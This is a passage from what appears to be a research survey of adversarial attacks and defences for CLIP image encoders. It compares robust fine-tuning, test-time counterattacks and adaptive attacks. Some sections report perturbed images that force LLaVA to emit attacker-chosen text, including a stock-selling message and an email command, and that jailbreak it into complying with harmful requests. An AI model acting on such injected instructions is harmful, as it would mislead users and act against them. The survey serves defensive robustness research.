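This large gain took only two training passes (epochs) through ImageNet, which used about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP originally.

Retraining makes CLIP less accurate on unaltered images. The original encoder mislabels 4.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 mislabels 20.4%. Training at 2/255 reduces this accuracy by about half as much and gives better results against attacks at 2/255 than training at 4/255, but worse results against attacks at 4/255.

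TeCoA scores slightly higher than FARE on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, but with 1,000 images, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. TeCoA may also do better on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet contains many similar objects. Across 13 datasets other than ImageNet, the encoders trained at 4/255 averaged 61.1% clean accuracy with FARE and 54.2% with TeCoA, compared with 73.1% for the original CLIP encoder.

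FARE's average robust accuracy at 4/255 was also higher, 32.4% to 31.9%, but that lead comes entirely from PCAM, the tissue dataset with two labels. FARE scored 50.0% there without an attack and 50.2% under attack at either budget. Presumably the encoder gives nearly every sample the same label regardless of the image, so attacks rarely change it. Without PCAM, the two averages are practically equal, at about 31%.

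### Weaker versions trained on TinyImageNet

Many papers fine-tune on TinyImageNet instead, and their TeCoA and FARE encoders do much worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results from an earlier paper for ViT-B/32 encoders trained this way. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy was 28.18% and FARE's was 23.37%. The ViT-L/14 versions were more than twice as accurate at 2/255.

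The setups differ in encoder size, training images, the perturbation budget used in training (1/255 instead of 2/255 or 4/255) and the number of PGD steps during training (two instead of ten). Other results help to separate the effects of these differences.

The smaller encoder cannot be the main reason, because Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on full ImageNet at 2/255 and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 2/255 was 42.25% with TeCoA and 49.13% with FARE. The number of PGD steps in training matters little for robustness on datasets not used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues compared the original TeCoA version of ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet for ten epochs with two steps, with their own version, trained for two epochs with ten steps. Both averaged 38.2% accuracy under attack at 1/255 on 13 other datasets, although the ten-step version was 17 points more robust on ImageNet.

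The original TeCoA encoder had the same training budget and number of steps as the TinyImageNet version, which averaged 27.23% over 15 datasets. The comparison is rough because the lists of datasets overlap but are not identical, but it suggests that the difference comes from the training images. TinyImageNet has a fifth of ImageNet's classes, far fewer pictures, and a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. A weak result for "TeCoA" or "FARE" may therefore reflect the training set more than the method.

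### Making LLaVA output a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the retrained encoders into LLaVA, without changing its language model, and again tried to make it output a chosen text exactly. The six target texts included "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", a link to a website, and a command to send an email. For each target, they attacked 25 photographs, with 10,000 iterations per photograph.

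At 2/255, the attack had succeeded on all 25 photographs for every target with the original encoder, but it never succeeded with the TeCoA and FARE encoders. At 4/255, it succeeded on 5 of 150 photographs against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and on 3 of 150 against the corresponding FARE encoder, but on none against the encoders trained at 4/255. (Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.)

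At 2/255, attacks with 500 iterations succeeded against the original encoder 59.3% of the time, and for one target only 7 times out of 25. A test this short would have made an undefended system look partly safe. At 4/255, attacks with 500 iterations succeeded every time.

The retrained encoders do much less well when the attacker only wants to spoil the caption, which is easier than forcing the model to produce an exact sentence. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 102.4 to 57.1 under an attack at 2/255 and to 40.9 at 4/255. The original encoder did far worse, scoring 3.1 at 4/255, but a user of the FARE encoder would still get a much worse description of the picture than without the attack.

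### Attempts to win back clean accuracy

Xing and colleagues attribute part of the drop in clean accuracy to overfitting, because fine-tuned encoders can be more accurate than the original on clean images from the fine-tuning dataset. The ViT-L/14 results fit this explanation. TeCoA training at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered the average on the other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

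Wang, Zhang and colleagues had the same worry about applying adversarial training directly to CLIP. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds terms to TeCoA's loss that keep the label probabilities close to the original model's. In the TinyImageNet comparison, PMG-AFT improved on TeCoA's CIFAR-10 accuracy, from 66.14% to 74.62% on clean images and from 28.18% to 44.12% under AutoAttack, so part of TeCoA's drop in clean accuracy was unnecessary for robustness.

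*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) replaced class names with descriptions of about 50 words, which a vision-language model wrote for each ImageNet picture. Its method, QT-AFT, adds a contrastive loss on these captions to FARE's loss. Besides the object that the class name covers, a caption mentions colours, materials and surroundings that may matter for other labels.

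On CIFAR-10, QT-AFT's version of ViT-L/14 reached 86.1% clean accuracy and 40.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. In the same test, the published FARE encoder reached 80.6% and 38.0%, and TeCoA reached 77.4% and 36.7%. The gain in clean accuracy is substantial, but the gain in robustness is within the noise of a 1,000-image sample. It is also unclear whether the captions caused the improvement. When Waseda and colleagues trained the ViT-B/16 encoder with the same loss but used class names instead of captions, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75.0% clean and 32.4% robust, compared with 70.9% and 33.2% with captions. Averaged over all the unfamiliar datasets, captions did better by about two points on both measures.

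**Confidence weighting.** Naghavian and Tavassolipour argue that training wastes effort on images the encoder already handles. Their method, CAW, penalises the difference between the retrained model's probabilities on the attacked image and the original model's on the clean image. It multiplies this penalty by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label on the attacked image, so an image at 90% gets a weight of 0.1 and one at 20% gets 0.8. Another term keeps the two encoders' embeddings of the attacked image close together.

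After training on TinyImageNet, CAW reached 82.96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.35% under AutoAttack at 1/255, which are 8 and 3 points higher than PMG-AFT, respectively. The published breakdown includes no run with the penalty unweighted, so it is unclear whether the weighting itself helps.

**Text-guided constraints.** Cui and colleagues start from the geometry that FARE ignores. If an image embedding moves by Δ, the lead of label i over label j changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · Δ. Movement at right angles to wᵢ − wⱼ has no effect on that pair, yet FARE penalises movement in every direction equally. Their method, TRAG, replaces the squared distance with

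Δᵀ M Δ

where the matrix M makes some directions more expensive than others. To build M, the program computes how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name responds to small changes in the text encoder's input. Directions with a strong response get a large penalty, on the theory that they correspond to changes in meaning, and the class names most similar to the image count most. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

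These are its results for ViT-B/32, with training and testing at 2/255. AGFT, another 2026 method, trains CLIP to match the original model's softened label probabilities instead of a single correct label.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.55% | 0.11% | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TeCoA | 73.45% | 42.25% | 49.20% | 26.33% |
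| FARE | 78.40% | 49.13% | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| PMG-AFT | 80.13% | 51.21% | 54.08% | 31.99% |
| QT-AFT | 82.47% | 52.69% | 56.07% | 29.86% |
| AGFT | 83.10% | 53.56% | 56.35% | 33.60% |
| TRAG | 86.01% | 56.82% | 59.60% | 35.09% |

TRAG has cut the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 points. The loss is still large on other datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that look little like ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy fell from 43.72% to 22.80%.

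TRAG's embeddings moved further from the originals than FARE's did, but under attack it kept 46.3% of the original model's correct answers, compared with 39.7% for FARE. This supports the idea that the direction of movement matters as well as the distance, but the matrix M accounts for little of the improvement in accuracy. When Cui and colleagues penalized movement equally in all directions and kept the rest of their training recipe, average accuracy was 58.69% on clean images and 34.44% on attacked ones, both within a percentage point of TRAG's. Most of the gain over FARE must come from the rest of the recipe, which combines a FARE-like penalty with TeCoA's loss.

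### The budget that still breaks the best encoders

Attacks at 4/255 still cause the retrained models to mislabel most images. QT-AFT's 40.6% is the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy at that budget among these results. On ViT-B/32, TRAG's average accuracy over 16 datasets falls from 54.55% to 22.18% at 4/255, even when the model is trained at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues consider a perturbation of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user paying close attention might notice one of 4/255.

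The accuracies also give a rough estimate of the median minimum distance. For TeCoA's ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls below 50% between 2/255 and 4/255, and linear interpolation puts the median at about 2.9/255. The median for undefended ViT-B/32 in RoZ was about 0.5/255. The encoders and attacks differ, but retraining seems to mean that an attacker must change each colour value roughly five or six times as much.

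Gradient masking probably doesn't account for this robustness, since stronger attacks find few adversarial examples that PGD misses. CAW's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 was 48.21% under 100 steps of PGD, 47.68% under CW and 47.35% under AutoAttack.

Some newer methods are designed to resist attacks with larger budgets than those used in training. *TIMA* trains at 1/255 but requires the correct label to win by an extra margin and spreads the text embeddings apart. Under PGD, its average accuracy exceeds TeCoA's by 4.69 points at 1/255 and by 13.30 points at 8/255. The protection that retrained encoders give LLaVA also weakens at large budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA complied with 13 requests when the image was unaltered, 16 at a budget of 32/255, and 23 at 64/255, which allows a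 change of up to a quarter of the full colour range.

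## Test-time counterattack: altering the image before classification

Xing and colleagues defend CLIP by altering the image, without changing the model's weights. Just before CLIP classifies an image, their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds a perturbation to undo any that an attacker has added. TTC needs no training, labels or second network.

### False stability

TTC relies on a difference in how clean and attacked images respond to random noise. Xing and colleagues measure the response with

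τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here f is the image encoder, and the noise n moves each colour value up or down by a random amount within a fixed limit. If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15.

Xing and colleagues averaged τ over 100 random images from each dataset, both clean and attacked at 1/255. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones. With stronger noise, τ rose disproportionately for the attacked images. They call this false stability because an attacked image's embedding appears stable until the noise is strong enough.

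The paper's explanation of false stability uses the fact that small noise n moves the embedding by approximately J·n, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. The attack has followed the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise has only a tiny component along them. But this is also true of random noise added to a clean image, and the argument doesn't show why the response in all the other directions should shrink. The evidence for false stability therefore comes from the measurement rather than the derivation.

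An earlier method, Hedge Defense, was based on the opposite finding, that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. Its developers worked with networks already trained to resist attacks, which may explain the difference. Kim and Um later measured τ on 20 datasets and found that it does not consistently rise or fall as attacks get stronger. On sketches of ImageNet objects, for instance, it rose as the attack budget increased from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255.

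### The counterattack step by step

For each incoming image x, the program does the following:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 to every colour value and computes τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and has CLIP classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, it takes two gradient steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the distance between the new embedding and the original one. After each step, it brings δ back within 4/255.
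4. It averages the starting noise and the two later perturbations, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, and has CLIP classify the result.

The random start is necessary because the distance is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0, so there is no slope to follow from there.

Schlarmann and colleagues had used the same objective to attack CLIP without labels. TTC uses it as a defence, on the theory that the attacker has already moved the embedding to a wrong position, so a strong push away from there is likely to help. *ATAC* objects that nothing in the objective directs the embedding towards the correct label. The push can help only if leaving the wrong label's region usually leads back to the correct label's region.

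The extra gradient steps slow classification. *ATAC* reports that classifying 1,000 images took about 21 seconds with TTC and 4 seconds without it.

### Results against ten-step PGD

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on ViT-B/32 with PGD-10 at 1/255. They compared it with random noise alone and with an older defence that averages CLIP's answers over nine versions of the image, made by flipping and cropping it:

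| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.12% | 0.74% | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| Random noise | 81.18% | 2.01% | 61.61% | 3.86% |
| Flips and crops | 84.74% | 41.35% | 61.79% | 33.28% |
| TTC | 81.18% | 28.75% | 59.75% | 39.17% |

Flips and crops did better than TTC on CIFAR-10, but less reliably. Over three runs, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 6.14 points for flips and crops and 0.18 for TTC.

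TTC and random noise have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the noise in the first step accounts for the whole loss of clean accuracy there. The threshold prevented the counterattack on practically all clean CIFAR-10 images, but also on many attacked ones. When Xing and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.75% to 52.36%, but average clean accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 59.75% to 47.75%.

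On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.2 is already too high. Clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39%, whereas noise alone left it at 59.34%, so the program must have counterattacked many clean images. Xing and colleagues chose the threshold using clean images, which avoids tuning it to one attack, but no single value suits both datasets.

At an attack budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five. Average robust accuracy was 20.63%, compared with 7.79% for flips and crops. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 28.51% and 3.47%. The additional steps also reduced clean accuracy further, to 34.00% on ImageNet. In practice, a defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so can't match the number of steps to it. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the attack is unknown.

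TTC also improves the robustness of fine-tuned encoders. At 1/255, it raised FARE's average robust accuracy from 20.00% to 33.85%, but TeCoA's only from 26.54% to 29.06%. Fine-tuning makes an encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, including those made by a counterattack, but FARE keeps more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA does.

### An attacker who knows the model but not the defence

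In all these tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know that the user will alter the image. The program computes each attack on undefended CLIP and then applies TTC. This amounts to a transfer attack, with undefended CLIP as the substitute and the defended system as the target. The 28.75% therefore measures how often TTC repairs an image made to fool undefended CLIP, not one made to fool the defended system.

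Malik and colleagues make the same assumption. They argue that it is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a user has added to it. This is reasonable for an attacker who has never heard of the defence, but anyone can read about TTC and download its code, and an attacker who only suspects its use can still prepare for it.

The assumption also makes comparisons with fine-tuning unfair. TeCoA averaged 26.54% in the same experiment, compared with 39.17% for TTC, but the attack on TeCoA used the gradients of the retrained encoder, which is the entire defence. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, conclude from a table with the same TTC figures that training-free defences are more robust than fine-tuning. Their comparison has the same flaw, and it also lists the weaker versions of TeCoA and FARE, trained on TinyImageNet.

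Xing and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), whose *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* found that attacks designed for test-time defences can circumvent them. In an appendix, they describe such an attack on TTC. The attacker maximises the classification loss of the image after the counterattack, L(f(x + δ*(x)), y), where δ*(x) is the perturbation that TTC would add. Since computing δ* exactly at every step would be slow, they approximate it with a single gradient step from random noise. They write that this attack may break TTC, but give no results.

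### How to attack the whole system

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker targets the whole process from input image to final label as a single function. If every part of it is differentiable, ordinary PGD is enough. Test-time defences usually contain non-differentiable parts, but evaluators have standard ways to work around these.

If the defence adds random noise, a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

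A hard threshold has no useful slope, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth curve while computing gradients. For TTC, *ATAC* multiplies the counterattack by σ(40 · (0.2 − τ)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The multiplier is 0.88 at τ = 0.15 and 0.12 at τ = 0.25.

The attacker can leave other steps, such as taking the sign of a gradient, unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the attacker treats these steps as the identity function, so the gradient passes straight through them.

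The attacker uses these substitutions only to find a perturbation. The resulting image must still fool the real defence, including its threshold. An attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor approximation, so robust accuracy measured under an adaptive attack remains an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

*ATAC* tested two adaptive attacks on TTC, Lure and Avoid, at 4/255 with ten steps each. Lure makes TTC run its counterattack and searches for an image that CLIP still mislabels afterwards. Avoid raises τ so that TTC treats the image as clean. On six datasets, excluding CIFAR-10, TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.46% under ordinary PGD to 1.28% under Lure and 2.78% under Avoid.

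The accuracies under the adaptive attacks are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests small samples. The listed settings also give TTC a counterattack budget of 2/255 instead of the usual 4/255, so a weaker defence may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Even so, accuracy this close to zero is strong evidence that TTC offers little protection against an attacker who expects it.

### A hundred steps instead of ten

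TTC may also be fragile against an attacker who does not expect it. Kim and Um attacked undefended CLIP with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and TTC kept only 6.8% accuracy on average over ten datasets. On nine of those datasets, TTC averaged 16.7% in the original ten-step test.

The number of attack steps may not be the only reason for the drop. Kim and Um used the released code's default settings, while Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps for this budget. TTC is sensitive to such choices. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, Kim and Um measured 4.6% at a counterattack budget of 4/255, 0.8% at 8/255 and 25.8% at 16/255.

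Malik and colleagues got a very different result for the same kind of attack. Under 100 steps at 4/255, TTC kept 31.33% accuracy on nine datasets, for which the original ten-step results average 21.7%. The choice of datasets explains part of the disagreement with Kim and Um, because only Malik and colleagues' set includes CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where TTC does well. It doesn't explain why accuracy was higher under the longer attack than under the original one. Extra steps make an attack stronger against the model it targets without necessarily making its images harder for a separate defence to repair.

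### Later defences

Several later methods try to improve on TTC, and some no longer change the image at all.

*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) keeps TTC's objective but searches more widely. Its method, DOC, adds a random component perpendicular to each gradient step and carries over part of the previous step. It also averages the noise test over several draws and adjusts the counterattack's strength smoothly instead of switching it on or off. On CIFAR-10, under PGD-10 at 4/255, DOC reached 38.14% accuracy, compared with 30.25% for TTC. The wider search provides most of the robustness gain, while the new noise test mainly preserves accuracy on clean images.

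ATAC corrects the embedding instead of the image. It makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and computes the difference between the original embedding and each copy's embedding. These differences point in similar directions for attacked images and are scattered for clean ones. If their average cosine similarity to the mean difference exceeds 0.85, ATAC shifts the original embedding by seven times the mean difference.

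MAC, by Kim and Um, counterattacks two versions of the image, the original and a slightly altered copy, and averages the results. It sets the strength of the counterattack by measuring how far the embedding moves after a small random change such as a shift, blur or rotation. The embeddings of attacked images move more than those of clean images under these changes, but less under faint noise. Without the geometric changes, robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

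ReACT-CLIP, by Malik and colleagues, uses the second half of false stability, the sharp rise in movement under stronger noise. It measures the embedding's movement under weak and strong noise, d_low and d_high, and computes

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

The correction is stronger when r is higher. The program makes ten noisy copies of the image, with a noise level of 0.03 + 0.042r, and averages their embeddings. It then moves the original embedding in the direction of this average, by twice the distance between them. For example, if d_low is 0.1 and d_high is 0.3, r is 2 and the noise level is 0.114. To avoid altering clean images, ReACT-CLIP adds r to a measure of how much the label probabilities change under slight alterations, and makes the correction only if the sum is at least 0.7.

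Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, edit the model so that it reveals attacks. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a network respond in a particular way to a trigger. Here the defender installs it, and the trigger is the typical effect of an attack on the activations, or internal values, of one layer. Wang and colleagues estimate that effect from 1,000 ImageNet pictures attacked at 1/255. They keep only the part that lies in directions clean images rarely use, which gives a trigger direction t. They then choose an output direction y and change the layer's weights W to

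W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

If an image's activation contains c · t, the layer's output now gains c · y, so a large response along y indicates an attack. The program then alters any suspicious image, taking two steps away from its current embedding, as TTC does, and one step that moves its activations back towards those of clean images.

These are the headline results:

| Defence | What it changes | Test | Average robust accuracy |
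|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | Image | PGD-10, 4/255, 16 datasets | 31.02% |
| ATAC | Embedding | PGD-10, 4/255, 13 datasets | 80.94% |
| MAC | Two versions of the image | PGD-100, 4/255, 10 datasets | 45.2% |
| ReACT-CLIP | Embedding | PGD-10, 4/255, 12 datasets | 61.04% |
| Backdoor as Probe | One layer's weights, then the image | PGD-10, 1/255, 16 datasets | 52.3% |

The tests differ in budget, number of steps, datasets and encoder. Backdoor as Probe used ViT-B/16, while ATAC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP used ViT-B/32. Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the rest unaltered. None of the headline figures comes from an adaptive attack.

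### When accuracy rises under attack

Malik and colleagues removed some of these differences by running several defences on the same 12 datasets with PGD-10:

| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| DOC | 43.65% | 32.44% | 9.77% | 2.08% |
| MAC | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

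MAC's accuracy rises as the attack budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget could reuse the smaller perturbations. MAC's true accuracy at 4/255 in this test is therefore no higher than about 24%, and ReACT-CLIP's is no higher than about 58%. Malik and colleagues explain that ReACT-CLIP leaves some faint attacks uncorrected because they are harder to tell from clean images. An attacker who knew this would choose a faint attack even with a larger budget.

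On CIFAR-10, ATAC correctly classified 91.80% of images attacked at 4/255, but only 79.39% of clean ones. At 127.5/255, where the attack may change each colour value by up to half the full range, accuracy rose to 98.25%. Since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy above clean accuracy means that the attack is helping the defence classify images correctly.

*ATAC* offers a convincing explanation. An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct label, so the direction of the push reveals that label. ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower against attacks that reveal less, at 59.70% when the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped and 53.50% when it aimed at a chosen wrong label, as Fort's did. The targeted attack reduced average accuracy across six datasets from 81.36% to 35.44%. Even these attacks did not take the defence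 into account.

Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy much further. At a budget of 4/255, on the six datasets used for the adaptive test of TTC, ATAC's accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under Lure and to 24.25% under Avoid. Kim and Um designed an attack that runs all of MAC at each step, which reduced MAC's average accuracy from 45.2% to 17.5%. By comparison, TRAG, the best retrained ViT-B/32 encoder discussed earlier, averaged about 22% at this budget on 16 datasets against attacks that used its own gradients.

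Testing every defence with the same adaptive attack wouldn't give a fair ranking either. Kim and Um designed their attack for MAC and also ran it on R-TPT, a defence that adjusts the text prompt for each image. R-TPT kept 36.2%, about twice as much as MAC, but for R-TPT this was only a transfer attack.
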